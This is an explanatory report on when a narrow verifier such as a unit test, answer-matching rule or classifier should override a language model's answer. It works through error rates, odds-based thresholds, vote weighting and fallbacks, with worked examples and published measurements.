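# When a Narrow Verifier Should Override a General Model's Judgment

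## What does it mean for a narrow verifier to override a general model?

Large language models now do much of their work alongside smaller programs that compute or check a result, and the two sometimes disagree. Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust Tools?*, give an example from mathematics. A model had to find the square of the smallest distance between the origin and the curve y = ½x² − 9. It reasoned its way to 18. The code it had written and run for the same problem returned 17. The model kept its own number, and that was wrong. The problem is easy enough to settle by hand: on the curve x² = 2y + 18, so the squared distance x² + y² equals (y + 1)² + 17, which never falls below 17. (The value 18 belongs to the points where the curve crosses the horizontal axis.)

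Only one number could be returned as the answer, and here the model chose which. A different design would have returned the code's result automatically. Whether that design is more reliable depends on whether the model or the code tends to be right when they disagree.

A general model is a broadly capable system, usually a large language model, whose answer something else judges or replaces. A narrow verifier, or checker for short, tests one property or handles one kind of case. Examples include unit tests, calculators, proof checkers and classifiers trained to spot a single disease. Overriding the general model means letting the verifier's verdict or answer prevail over the model's. The Python interpreter in the example is a slightly awkward verifier because it produced its own answer, 17, without judging the model's 18. The verdict came only from comparing the two. The interpreter also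 ran code that the model had written, so the check was not fully independent of the model.

### What a verifier compares an answer with

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of verifier errors in language model training and groups verifiers by what they compare a response with. A slightly finer version of this grouping has four kinds of verifier.

Some verifiers extract the model's final answer and compare it with a reference answer by matching text, allowing a numerical tolerance, or testing whether two expressions are algebraically equal. Plain text matching treats "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers. All of these methods require an answer that is already known, which is normal in training and benchmarking but rare when a user asks a new question.

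Other verifiers run the model's program on chosen inputs and compare the output with the expected result. Verifiers can also apply formal rules, as the proof checker Lean does when it tests whether each step of a proof follows from what came before. Gupta and Joshi count proof checking as a form of execution, but it is useful to separate the two because a unit test covers only the inputs someone wrote down, while a checked proof covers every case included in its formal statement.

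The fourth basis is learned judgment, where the verifier is itself a trained model. The main distinction here comes from *VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026), a design for language-model agents, which separates "gates", checks written as ordinary program logic, from "judges", calls to a model with questions that no gate can answer. A gate gives the same verdict every time, but Afoud and Wu point out that this makes it repeatable, not necessarily correct. A gate passes any wrong answer whose error its rule doesn't cover.

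Real projects often combine several kinds of verifier. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) uses exact text matching for one set of questions, a symbolic equality check for mathematics, code execution for programming tasks, and a small language model as judge for trivia and medical questions. An answer reported as correct has therefore passed one of four checks, which have different weaknesses.

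Software testers met the same problem decades earlier, and they call a procedure that separates correct from incorrect behaviour a "test oracle". *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines a test oracle as a partial function, which returns true or false for some inputs and nothing for others. A verifier that returns nothing on unfamiliar cases is much safer to use for overriding a general model than one that always returns an answer. A specialist's range of competence is the set of cases on which its measured accuracy holds. A blind spot is a class of cases, inside or outside that range, on which it errs predictably rather than at random.

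### Four powers, and what happens after a veto

A verifier's verdict can bind the general model to different degrees. At the weakest, the verdict is advice, which the model reads and may ignore. The interpreter's result of 17 was only advice. Afoud and Wu do not count advice as verification. In their design, a separate controller enforces every verdict, and the model cannot proceed past a rejection.

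A veto blocks an answer without supplying another. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024) presents a planning system that uses vetoes. A language model proposes a plan, "hard" critics check matters such as timing and resources, and the system outputs the plan only if every hard critic approves it. Language models may serve as critics of style, but only the hard critics guarantee correctness.

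Replacement puts the verifier's own answer in place of the model's, which requires more of the verifier than a veto does. To veto 18 in the curve problem, a verifier needs only one closer point on the curve, such as (4, −1), at squared distance 17. To replace 18 with 17, it has to establish that no point is closer still. *Notes2Skills* (2026), which describes software for processing nanopore measurements, separates the two powers for roughly this reason. Its verifier can block an unsupported proposal to skip a data file and flag the file for human review. It can substitute its own cut-off point only when exactly one stored candidate matches a calibrated drop in the signal.

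In a takeover, the verifier stops the general system's action and acts in its place. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, worked out the theory for monitors that watch an untrusted program. The simplest monitor can only halt the program. A stronger one can also veto single actions by suppressing them while the program continues, and another can take over by inserting actions the program never requested. Ligatti and colleagues require any such monitor to be sound, meaning that all output obeys the policy, and transparent, meaning that a program that already obeys the policy runs with its meaning unchanged. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, because a monitor that lets nothing through is sound.

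A verifier may also have the power to override but no grounds for using it. *Requirement-Bound Verified Commissioning* (2026) describes a system in which an external gate decides whether to release a plan, using a written requirement and a user's answers to questions. If the requirement leaves a fact open, the user's answer is the only source for it, so the gate has no independent basis for rejecting a wrong answer.

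Every veto needs a fallback, which is what the system does next: try again, use another answer, ask a person or abstain. Handing the case to another model or expert is called deferral, and a sequence of models that each either answer or pass the case on is called a cascade. Afoud and Wu's system allows a fixed number of rejections at each stage, then abstains and reports which stage failed. The fallback, which designers tend to treat as a detail, determines whether a veto does any good, as some simple counting shows.

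### Right or wrong, accepted or rejected

Suppose a general model answers 100 questions, 80 of them correctly, and a verifier then judges each answer. The counts are invented.

| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is right (80) | 68, correct acceptance | 12, false rejection |
| Answer is wrong (20) | 2, false acceptance | 18, correct rejection |

The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts, here 2 of 20, or 10 percent. The false rejection rate is the share of right answers that it rejects, here 12 of 80, or 15 percent. Barr and colleagues call the two ideals soundness (every answer the oracle accepts is right) and completeness (the oracle accepts every right answer).

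The share of rejections that are mistakes is easy to confuse with the false rejection rate, which is the share of right answers that get rejected. Of the 30 answers this verifier rejects, 12 were right, so 40 percent of its rejections are mistakes, even though its false rejection rate is only 15 percent. Gupta and Joshi report an audit in which 38.5 percent of rejected responses turned out to be correct. That figure is the share of rejections that were mistakes, and working out the false rejection rate from it requires knowing how many right answers the checker accepted.

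A verifier can reject correct work or accept incorrect work. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) had language models write verifiers for other agents' tasks. For a banking task, one model wrote a list of permitted tools that left out a harmless look-up query the task allowed. All nine valid solutions used that query, so the verifier rejected them. Gupta and Joshi mention a mathematics checker that wrongly accepts answers off by one whenever the reference answer is 10,000 or larger.

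An override is helpful if it turns a wrong result into a right one and harmful if it does the reverse. The table alone doesn't determine how many overrides are of each kind. If the fallback is a second attempt that is right half the time, whichever answer it replaces, it corrects 9 of the 18 rejected wrong answers and spoils 6 of the 12 rejected right ones, raising the number of right answers from 80 to 83. If the second attempt is right only 30 percent of the time, the same verifier leaves the system with about 77. Abstention produces no helpful overrides in this strict sense. It leaves 70 answers, 68 of them right, and 30 questions unanswered. Whether that is an improvement depends on how harmful a wrong answer is compared with no answer.

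Another common fallback is to keep sampling new answers until the verifier accepts one. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) shows that, with unlimited tries, the accuracy of the final answers approaches the share of accepted answers that are right. Here that share is 68 of 70, so accuracy would approach about 97 percent if all the questions were equally hard. But questions always vary in difficulty, and on a question that the model always gets wrong, sampling either continues until the verifier accepts a wrong answer or never ends.

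Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) draw a similar distinction between "corrective" and "detrimental" overriding in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, although they study people overriding AI. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) cautions that when the first decision and the advice agree, nobody can tell which one the decision-maker relied on. The same problem applies to a verifier and a model, so an override can be identified only when the two disagree.

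### The trouble with "false positive"

Most papers report these errors as false positives and false negatives, but they define the terms differently. For Gupta and Joshi, a false positive is a reward for a wrong response, and in *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) it is likewise the acceptance of a flawed proof. In *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), which covers the use of language models for economic theory, a false positive is an unwarranted objection to a sound claim. *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?* (2026) uses the term for abandoning a search branch that could still have led to a solution.

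The confusion arises because "positive" means a good answer when the verifier's job is to recognise good answers, but a fault when its job is to find faults. *When Verification Fails* (2026) uses both meanings, so a correct rejection is a true negative in one of its tables and a true positive in another.

The terms "false acceptance" and "false rejection" have no such ambiguity, so this report uses only them from here on. They come from biometrics. NIST defines the *false accept rate (FAR)* as the proportion of wrongful identity claims that a system confirms, and the *false reject rate* as the proportion of truthful claims that it denies.

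### Calibration and AUROC

Many verifiers and most general models can score how likely an answer is to be right. Two properties of these scores matter, and a system can have either without the other.

Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a model gives ten answers at 90 percent confidence and nine are right, it is calibrated at that level. If it gives ten more at 60 percent and only four are right, the gap between confidence and accuracy is 20 points. The average gap over all twenty answers is 10 points, which many papers report as the expected calibration error.

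AUROC measures ranking as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. If three right answers have scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two wrong ones have 0.6 and 0.3, there are six pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer scores higher in every pair except 0.4 and 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is chance. Ties count half, as *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) states. The formula in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) omits this half credit, so a model with the same confidence in everything would score 0 under it.

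If the constant model is right 70 percent of the time and always states 70 percent confidence, its calibration is perfect but its AUROC is 0.5, as *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) points out. Its confidence matches its average accuracy but doesn't help identify which answers to override. Halving all five scores in the example above changes the accuracy they imply but leaves the AUROC at 0.83. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) favors AUROC because this kind of rescaling doesn't affect it, and models' stated confidence is often on the wrong scale.

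### Why neither side can always win

In the case of 17 and 18, the interpreter's answer was correct only for the program it received. If the model had typed +9 where the problem has −9, the interpreter would have run that program just as exactly and returned 81. Xu and colleagues warn against accepting tool results blindly. A specialist's accuracy is measured on some set of cases, and many specialists also return confident verdicts on cases outside that set.

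The less capable system can be the better one to trust on a particular question, as in the original example, where the Python interpreter cannot read the question. Overall capability is an average over many questions, so it does not settle a disagreement about one of them. Suppose that 20 of 100 questions need exact arithmetic. A general model gets 14 of those right and 76 of the other 80. A specialist solver gets 19 of the arithmetic questions right and 50 of the rest. Always trusting the model yields 90 right answers, and always trusting the specialist yields 69. Trusting the specialist on arithmetic and the model elsewhere yields 95, but this requires knowing in advance which questions need exact arithmetic.

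It is also not enough to pair two judges and expect them to resolve their disagreements. Mishra and colleagues cite an analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

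## How strong must a verdict be to reverse the model's answer?

A rejection makes an answer less likely to be right, but the answer may still be right more often than not. How far the likelihood falls depends on three numbers: the probability p that the model was right before the check, the verifier's false acceptance rate a, and its false rejection rate b. In a share p × b of all cases, the model is right and the verifier rejects the answer anyway. In a share (1 − p) × (1 − a), the model is wrong and the verifier catches it. Dividing one by the other gives the odds that a rejected answer was right:

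p/(1 − p) × b/(1 − a)

The first factor is the odds before the check. The second measures the strength of the verdict, and a smaller value means that a rejection counts more against the answer. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) proves the corresponding result for acceptances, which multiply the odds by (1 − b)/a. Both results are Bayes' theorem written with odds instead of probabilities.

In the earlier example with 80 right answers out of 100, the odds that an answer is right start at 4 to 1. That verifier has a = 0.10 and b = 0.15, so a rejection multiplies the odds by one sixth, which lowers them to 2 to 3. The answer then has a 40 percent chance of being right, the same figure we got by counting.

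Verdicts in working systems can be weaker than that. *CausalOdyssey* (2026) describes a system in which a language model proposes a rare disease for each patient and a verifier, also a language model, checks the proposal against evidence computed by ordinary code. The top diagnosis was right for 35.3 percent of all patients, 12.1 percent of those with a "refute" verdict and 51.4 percent of those with a "confirm" verdict. A "refute" verdict therefore cut the odds that the diagnosis was right to about a quarter, and a "confirm" verdict roughly doubled them.

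### Reversing a yes-or-no answer

On a yes-or-no question, rejecting one answer amounts to giving the other. Reversal therefore pays whenever a rejected answer is more likely wrong than right, which means that the odds above are below 1. Rearranged, the condition is

p < (1 − a)/(1 − a + b)

Suppose a verifier for yes-or-no questions accepts 20 percent of wrong answers and rejects 10 percent of right ones. A rejection makes the opposite answer more likely to be correct if the model's chance of being right before the verdict was below 0.80/0.90, or about 0.889.

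| Model accuracy | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled | Accuracy after reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 240 | 70 | 87.0% |
| 90% | 80 | 90 | 89.0% |
| 95% | 40 | 95 | 89.5% |

The verifier is the same in every row, but with a better model it has fewer wrong answers to catch and more right answers to wrongly reverse. A team that adds this verifier to a 70 percent model gains 17 points. If the team later upgrades to a 95 percent model and keeps the verifier, it loses 5.5 points compared with using the new model alone.

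The last column cannot exceed 90 percent, however good the model is. A system that reverses every rejected yes-or-no answer is correct exactly when the verdict is correct, and these verdicts are correct for 80 percent of the model's wrong answers and 90 percent of its right ones.

Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, states the break-even condition for any step that changes answers, including a second model call. The share of wrong answers the step corrects must exceed p/(1 − p) times the share of right answers it spoils, where p is the model's accuracy before the step. That multiplier is 3 at 75 percent accuracy and 19 at 95 percent. At 95 percent, a step that spoils more than one in 19 right answers lowers accuracy even if it corrects every error.

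Reitich applies this to results that Huang and colleagues published in 2024. GPT-4 answered 191 of 200 school arithmetic problems correctly, then reviewed its own answers and ended with 183. The review could have corrected at most the nine wrong answers, and it must have spoiled at least eight right ones. In Reitich's own experiment, Llama 3.2 answered 419 of 500 arithmetic problems correctly. After seeing worked solutions by another model, Mistral, it corrected 32 of its 81 errors and spoiled 114 right answers. Even correcting all 81 errors would not have made up for that loss. With the roles swapped, Mistral corrected 263 of 327 errors and spoiled 10 of 173 right answers. Mistral's lower starting score explains only part of the contrast, because it also corrected a larger share of its errors and spoiled a smaller share of its right answers.

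### False rejections cost more than they seem to

The threshold depends on the verifier's false acceptance rate, a, and false rejection rate, b, only through the ratio (1 − a)/b. When the model is usually right, a small change in b therefore matters far more than a small change in a. Among the error rates that Gupta and Joshi collected, a language model judging mathematics answers accepted 33.6 percent of wrong answers and rejected 16.2 percent of right ones. AceMath-7B-RM, a specialised scoring model, accepted only 2.0 percent of wrong answers but rejected 39.2 percent of right ones. If those rates carried over to yes-or-no questions, reversing the model's answer whenever the language model judge rejected it would improve accuracy for models that are up to 80 percent accurate. With AceMath-7B-RM, the limit would be 71 percent.

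At the other extreme, a checker that never rejects a right answer can safely veto any model's answer, however many errors it misses. *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a filter that came close to this. Models planned disaster-response work by chaining together tools from a set of 26 software tools, and the system sampled many plans per task and returned the most frequent one. The filter removed plans that did not fit the tools' declared inputs and outputs. It missed many bad plans that did fit, but it rejected none of the correct plans among 45,246 candidates. It changed the chosen plan in 16 cases, correcting six and spoiling none.

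Chen and colleagues also tried a more ambitious verifier, a language model that read the tool specifications and chose among the three most frequent plans. When the vote was wrong and a correct plan was in the top three, the verifier picked a correct one half the time, compared with 36 percent for a random choice. But across all contested cases, it corrected 90 errors and overturned 175 correct decisions.

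Most of that damage occurred in cases where the vote had been strong, because most of the correct decisions were in those cases. In the formula, p should therefore be the probability that the model is right on the case at hand. An answer that 30 of 32 samples share usually deserves a higher p than one that 12 share, and needs a stronger verdict to reverse it. Chen and colleagues accordingly let the verifier override only close votes, which removed much of the harm but also most of the benefit. The best cut-off, chosen after the results were known, gained four cases, while cut-offs chosen on other runs lost one.

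### When a veto leaves no answer

Most questions have more than two possible answers, and rejecting one of them supplies no other. Let f be the chance that the fallback produces a right answer on the cases that the verifier rejects, and let c be the fallback's cost, measured in right answers. The override pays only if f − c exceeds the chance that the rejected answer was right. (On a yes-or-no question, f is one minus that chance and c is zero, which gives back the earlier threshold.)

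For the verifier in the table, the chance that a rejected answer was right is 23 percent with the 70 percent model, 53 percent with the 90 percent model and 70 percent with the 95 percent model. If the fallback is an expert who gets 98 percent of rejected cases right, and the expert's time is valued at 0.3 of a right answer, the net value of calling the expert is 0.68. That is more than the 0.53 expected from keeping the 90 percent model's answer, but slightly less than the 0.70 expected from keeping the 95 percent model's.

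Asking the model to try again differs from reversing its answer, because a model that was right the first time often gives the same answer twice. *The Calibration Floor* (2026), which examines small models revising their own answers, therefore tracks two rates. The repair rate is the share of flagged wrong answers that revision corrects, and the damage rate is the share of flagged right answers that it makes wrong. With the 95 percent model, the verifier flags 40 wrong answers and 95 right ones. If a retry repairs half of the wrong answers and damages a tenth of the right ones, the system gains 20 right answers and loses 9.5. So a verifier that should not reverse this model's answers may still be worth using to request a second attempt. If the retry repairs only a tenth of the wrong answers, the system gains 4 and still loses 9.5, so the veto does harm again.

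Repair can fail completely. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026), which uses nearly the same accounting for claims about chemistry, identifies one reason. A model that never learned the identity of an obscure compound won't produce it on a second attempt, so better detection of such errors doesn't improve accuracy. The paper's system passes the correct reference value back to the model along with the flag.

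A verifier that chooses among a model's existing answers can correct an error only if one of those answers is right. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, sampled 16 responses to each of 150 competition mathematics questions from three open models. When the most frequent answer was wrong, the right one appeared among the 16 in only 43 percent of cases. Even a perfect verifier choosing among those responses could not have corrected the other 57 percent.

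The fallback may also get worse as the model gets better. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), the most accurate of three models, at 94 percent, corrected 16.7 percent of its own errors, while the two weaker models corrected 26.8 and 29.1 percent. Three models are thin evidence for a trend, but a plausible explanation is that a stronger model already gets the easy questions right, so its remaining errors are harder to correct. A repair rate measured on an older model could then be too high for a newer, more accurate one.

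### When a wrong answer costs more than silence

Suppose a right answer scores 1 point, a wrong answer loses L points, and giving no answer scores 0. If q is the probability that the answer is right, answering scores q − (1 − q)L on average, which is positive only when q exceeds L/(1 + L). This threshold is 50 percent when L is 1 and 90 percent when L is 9.

The same condition in odds is that q/(1 − q) must exceed L, which is easy to combine with a verdict. With the 95 percent model and the same verifier, a rejected answer has odds of 95 to 40, or about 2.4, and an accepted answer has odds of 855 to 10, or 85.5. The verdict therefore affects the decision only when L is between those two values. Below 2.4, the system should give its answer even after a rejection, and above 85.5, it should withhold its answer even after an acceptance.

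In the earlier abstention example, 12 of the 30 rejected answers were right and 18 were wrong, so withholding them is an improvement whenever the harm from a wrong answer is more than two thirds of the benefit from a right one.

### Adding up votes

With more than one judge, adding logarithms is easier than multiplying odds. Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, considered experts who vote between two options, each with a known probability of being right. The rule most likely to reach the right decision is to give an expert of accuracy r the weight ln(r/(1 − r)), add up the weights on each side and choose the side with the larger total. An expert who is right 90 percent of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and one who is right 99 percent of the time gets 4.60, slightly more than two of the 90 percent experts together. One who is right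 half the time gets zero. Below 50 percent the weight is negative, so the vote counts for the other side. Aksu similarly points out that a verifier that accepts wrong answers more readily than right ones becomes useful if the system swaps its verdicts.

Chair and Varshney (1986) solved a closely related problem in *Optimal Data Fusion in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems*, for sensors that report only whether they have detected something. Sensors can miss real targets and raise false alarms at different rates, so the weight of a sensor's report depends on whether it is a detection. For a verifier that accepts wrong answers with probability a and rejects right ones with probability b, an acceptance adds ln((1 − b)/a) to the log-odds that the model's answer is right. A rejection adds ln(b/(1 − a)), which is negative if the verifier is better than chance.

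With a = 0.20 and b = 0.10, those amounts are +1.50 and −2.08. A rejection lowers the 90 percent model's total from +2.20 to +0.12, so its answer narrowly stands. It lowers the 70 percent model's total from +0.85 to −1.23, so that answer is reversed. The threshold of 0.889 gave the same decisions.

Nitzan and Paroush (1984), in *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of Correct Decision*, added two more terms to the sum, one for how likely each option was before anyone voted and one for unequal stakes, as when a criminal jury regards a wrongful conviction as worse than a mistaken acquittal. If one kind of mistake is 20 times as bad as the other, the stakes contribute ln 20, or 3.00, slightly more than the 2.94 contributed by a single adviser who is right 95 percent of the time. When these two terms outweigh all the advisers together, the decision-maker should decide without consulting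 them.

In *Online Mixture of Experts*, Liu and Etesami (2025) apply the log-odds weights to committees of language models, but point out that the weights are guaranteed to be optimal only for choices between two answers. On an open question, two models can disagree and both be wrong.

### Why the weaker of two voters never prevails

When two voters disagree, log-odds weighting always sides with the more accurate one, because that voter has the larger weight. This assumes that each voter's accuracy is known and is the same whichever option is correct, that their errors are independent, and that neither the prior nor the stakes favour an option. The general version, in Nitzan and Paroush's 1984 paper, is that a group should follow its best member alone whenever that member's weight exceeds the combined weight of all the others.

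Suppose the model is right 90 percent of the time and the verifier 85 percent. They disagree on about 22 of every 100 questions. The model is right on 13.5 of those and the verifier on 8.5, so siding with the verifier would lower accuracy by five points. The model's answer is right 98 percent of the time when the verifier agrees with it and only 61 percent when the verifier disagrees. The verifier's vote therefore helps in deciding when to abstain or call a person, but it never justifies a reversal. The Bayesian threshold gives the same result, because it reduces to the verifier's own accuracy when a and b are equal.

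Adding a second verifier can change this. Two independent verifiers of 85 percent accuracy have a combined weight of 3.47 and can jointly overrule the 90 percent model. Thomopoulos, Viswanathan and Bougoulias proved in *Optimal Decision Fusion in Multiple Sensor Systems* (1987) that combining the decisions of two similar sensors cannot improve on one of them at the same false alarm rate, but combining three or more can. In their example, each of four sensors detects 95 percent of targets and raises a false alarm 5 percent of the time. Acting only when at least two sensors report a target raises detection to 99.95 percent and cuts false alarms to 1.4 percent.

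Ma and Zhang's experiments with pairs of language models are broadly consistent with the two-voter result. They replaced a model's majority answer when enough of eight responses from a second model agreed on a different one. When the second model was the less accurate of the pair and the threshold was five or six matching responses, the replacements spoiled more answers than they corrected, although the uncertainty range included no effect. A more accurate second model improved the weaker one's results at some settings, but no combination clearly outperformed the stronger model alone, so the weaker model's vote is a poor default.

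A checker that is less accurate than the model can still justify an override in two ways. One is by rejecting right answers much less often than it misses wrong ones. Suppose a checker misses half of all wrong answers but rejects only 1 percent of right ones. On a test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, its verdicts are right 74.5 percent of the time. Yet its threshold is 0.98, so overriding on its rejections improves the results of a model that is 97 percent accurate. On 1,000 of that model's yes-or-no answers, it corrects 15 and spoils about 10. The errors it misses do no extra harm, because the model's answer would have stood without the checker.

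The other way is through information about the individual case. This is why the specialist solver in the earlier example should have overridden the model on arithmetic, despite being worse overall. Thomopoulos and colleagues let each sensor send a few bits of confidence along with its decision, which brought performance close to that of a centre receiving all the raw data. Agreement between outputs can also indicate confidence. Ma and Zhang had a model write eight programs for each question and let five matching outputs override its majority answer. Per 100 cases, the programs corrected 2.81 wrong answers and replaced 0.67 correct answers with wrong ones. When six outputs had to match, the programs corrected 2.59 and made no correct answers wrong.

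### Rates from too few cases

So far we have treated a and b as known, but in practice they have to be estimated, and b, the most important one, is often small and estimated from a handful of mistakes. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) tests a checker built to have asymmetric errors on solutions to problems from the Putnam, an American university mathematics competition. Its rejection rule, set with 100 known valid solutions, rejected 2 of 50 valid test solutions and 45 of 58 invalid ones. Taken at face value, those rates give a threshold of 95 percent. But with only two mistakes in 50, the 95 percent confidence interval for b runs from about 0.5 to 14 percent. Even if the catch rate is exact, the threshold could then lie anywhere between 85 and 99 percent, so 50 cases are too few to determine whether this checker should reverse a 90 percent model.

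Log-odds weights make the problem worse. A checker that gets ten out of ten test cases right has an estimated accuracy of 100 percent and therefore an infinite weight, so it would override all other votes. Yet a checker with a true accuracy of 75 percent gets a perfect score about once in 18 tries. Berend and Kontorovich (2018) show in *Consistency of weighted majority votes* that no rule based on estimated accuracies is best for every set of true accuracies. One cautious alternative they analyse uses the estimated accuracy minus one half as the weight. This weight is never infinite, but it cannot take full advantage of a single outstanding expert. Reitich uses a milder fix, smoothing the estimate by adding half a success and half a failure to the counts. This turns ten out of ten into 95.5 percent and a weight of 3.04.

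Stricter rules can leave even fewer overrides to evaluate. When Ma and Zhang required all eight programs to agree, overrides occurred on only eight distinct questions. With less accurate helper models, they occurred on only two, which is too few to show that the rule is reliable even if every override was correct.

Even well-estimated rates can predict accuracy poorly when the mix of cases changes. Reitich measured correction and spoiling rates on arithmetic problems of five levels of complexity, then used the pooled rates to predict accuracy on new problems. The average error was 0.8 percentage points when the mix of levels stayed the same. It rose to 7.1 points when the mix shifted entirely to a single level, and using separate rates for each level reduced it to 3.8.

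Sometimes there are no known answers to check against. *Adaptive fusion by reinforcement learning for distributed detection systems* proposes scoring each sensor against the combined decision of all the others. This works if the others are mostly right, but a sensor will lose weight when it correctly disagrees with a mistake the others share.

### When errors depend on each other

The formula for a single verdict does not assume independence, as long as a and b describe this verifier's performance on this model's answers to this kind of question. Independence matters when someone uses rates measured on another model, combines an average error rate with the model's confidence on one case, or adds up several votes.

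The second of these is probably the easiest to overlook. Suppose the verifier accepts 20 percent of wrong answers on average but 80 percent of those the model gives confidently, perhaps because the same feature of the question leads both to err. With b = 0.10, the average rates imply that a rejection divides the odds by eight, but on a confident answer it only halves them. Anyone who used the average would reverse confident answers far too readily.

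It is a similar mistake to treat repeated acceptances from one verifier as independent evidence. If two verifiers err independently and each acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is right by 4.5, two acceptances multiply them by about 20. Asking one verifier twice doesn't have that effect. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) gives an example in which 60 percent of wrong answers each pass 75 percent of calls, and the rest each pass 5 percent. A single call accepts 47 percent of wrong answers, but a majority vote over very many calls accepts 60 percent, because answers that pass 75 percent of calls almost always win the vote. If the model is right 40 percent of the time, and 90 percent of its right answers always pass while the other 10 percent never do, repetition lowers the share of accepted answers that are right from 56 to 50 percent. Repetition can also help. If every right answer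 instead passes 60 percent of calls, that share rises from 46 to 53 percent.

Chair and Varshney's weights are optimal only when the decisions are independent once the truth is fixed and their error probabilities are known, as Abdelkader, Al-Dweik and colleagues (2026) explain in *Decision Fusion in Wireless Networks*. *Optimal Data Fusion of Correlated Local Decisions in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems* extends the rule to dependent errors, but this requires the correlations among every pair, triple and larger group of sensors. Ten sensors require 1,013 coefficients for each of the two possible states of the world, which few test sets could supply.

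An experiment in *When Verifiers Vote Backwards under Verdict Substitution* (2026) illustrates how much correlated errors can matter. On a panel judging whether answers were correct, it replaced one vote with a verifier's verdict and measured accuracy on the cases where that vote could decide the outcome. A verifier whose errors were correlated with the panel's lowered accuracy on those cases by 24.5 points. A stronger verifier raised it by 11.5 points, even after the experiment randomly flipped enough of its correct verdicts to match the first verifier's overall accuracy. The experiment used one fixed panel and set of tasks, so the size of the gap may not carry over to others.

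## How often do verifiers err, and on which cases?

Whether an override improves results depends on how often the verifier accepts wrong answers and how often it rejects right ones. Published rates for these errors range from zero to more than 80 percent. Part of that range comes from what each verifier compares an answer with. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, Gupta and Joshi report that a rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers but rejected 10.4 percent of the right ones. On the same problems, the language model judge from the earlier comparison made many errors of both kinds. The rest of the range comes from who wrote the verifier, which model it checked and how hard the questions were.

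### Rules that match answers

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three widely used programs that compare a model's final answer with a known reference answer. The questions came from four mathematics collections, and the answers from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an open reasoning model. When one of the programs accepted an answer, the answer was right about 99 percent of the time or more. But the simplest program, which mostly matches text, rejected an average of 14 percent of right answers. The other two can interpret mathematical notation, and they still rejected 7 to 8 percent. On a collection of questions from physics, finance and other fields, the three programs rejected between 42 and 65 percent of right answers. (GPT-4o decided which answers were really right, and its decisions agreed closely with those of two people on a sample of 1,000.)

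One rejected answer was 45°, where the reference answer was π/4. These are the same angle, but a program given only the two expressions cannot determine that the question was about angles.

The 99 percent figure is the precision of these programs, meaning the share of accepted answers that are right. It differs from one minus the false acceptance rate (the share of wrong answers that are accepted), and the difference grows as models improve. If half of the answers it checks are right, a program that accepts 93 percent of right answers with 99 percent precision accepts about 1 percent of the wrong ones. If 90 percent are right, it accepts more than 8 percent of the wrong ones at the same precision.

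Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *TinyV* that 38.5 percent of the answers a popular rule-based program rejected were correct. They had a small reasoning model answer more than 250,000 mathematics problems four times each and collected the 226,000 properly formatted answers that the program rejected. Two language models reviewed the rejections, and both judged the answer correct in 87,000 cases. The researchers checked 200 of those cases by hand and found one mistake.

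The paper's abstract wrongly applies the 38 percent to all of the model's responses. The audit's other numbers allow a rough estimate of the false rejection rate. The program rejected 226,000 of about a million answers and accepted the other 774,000 or so. If nearly all the accepted answers were right, and few answers lacked the required format, the program rejected 87,000 of about 861,000 right answers, or 10 percent. That estimate falls within the 7 to 14 percent that Huang and colleagues measured, so the two studies agree much better than the 38 percent figure suggests.

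Most of the false rejections in the *TinyV* audit came from how the answer or the reference was written. The most common cause was ordinary words in either one, followed by formatting, such as a missing space, and notation, such as an interval in place of an inequality. The rate of false rejections also depends heavily on the checker's settings. Gupta and Joshi describe a test in which four configurations of common mathematics checkers judged rewritten but mathematically identical versions of the reference answer. The strictest configuration accepted 53.8 percent of them and the most lenient 95.2 percent.

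A matching rule's acceptance is therefore strong evidence for overriding a general model, while its rejection is much weaker evidence. One sensible approach is to seek a second opinion only after a rejection. Huang and colleagues passed rejected answers to a small language model trained for the purpose. On their hardest mathematics collection, the share of right answers accepted rose from 88 to 98 percent, while precision fell from 98.8 to 98.0 percent.

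Matching errors can also occur without a reference answer, when a system compares a model's answer with a tool's. A false mismatch does little harm if the system returns the tool's answer, because the two are equivalent. But if the system vetoes the model's answer, it discards a right answer because of its formatting.

### Tests for programs

Unit tests tend to make the opposite mistake and accept wrong programs, because a program can fail on inputs that no test covers. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that gave HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, 80 times as many tests. Measured success rates fell by up to 19 to 29 percent. Stricter tests can also reject correct programs. On another problem set, MBPP, the original tests accepted 15.3 percent of the programs that an extended set rejected, but on inspection only about half of those programs were wrong.

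A fault in the software around the tests can have the same effect as a missing test. Before building VerifierBench, Yin and colleagues screened 267 tasks from existing benchmarks and removed 45 because of defects, mostly in the checking software. Of those 45, 35 came from one benchmark whose software counted skipped tests as passed.

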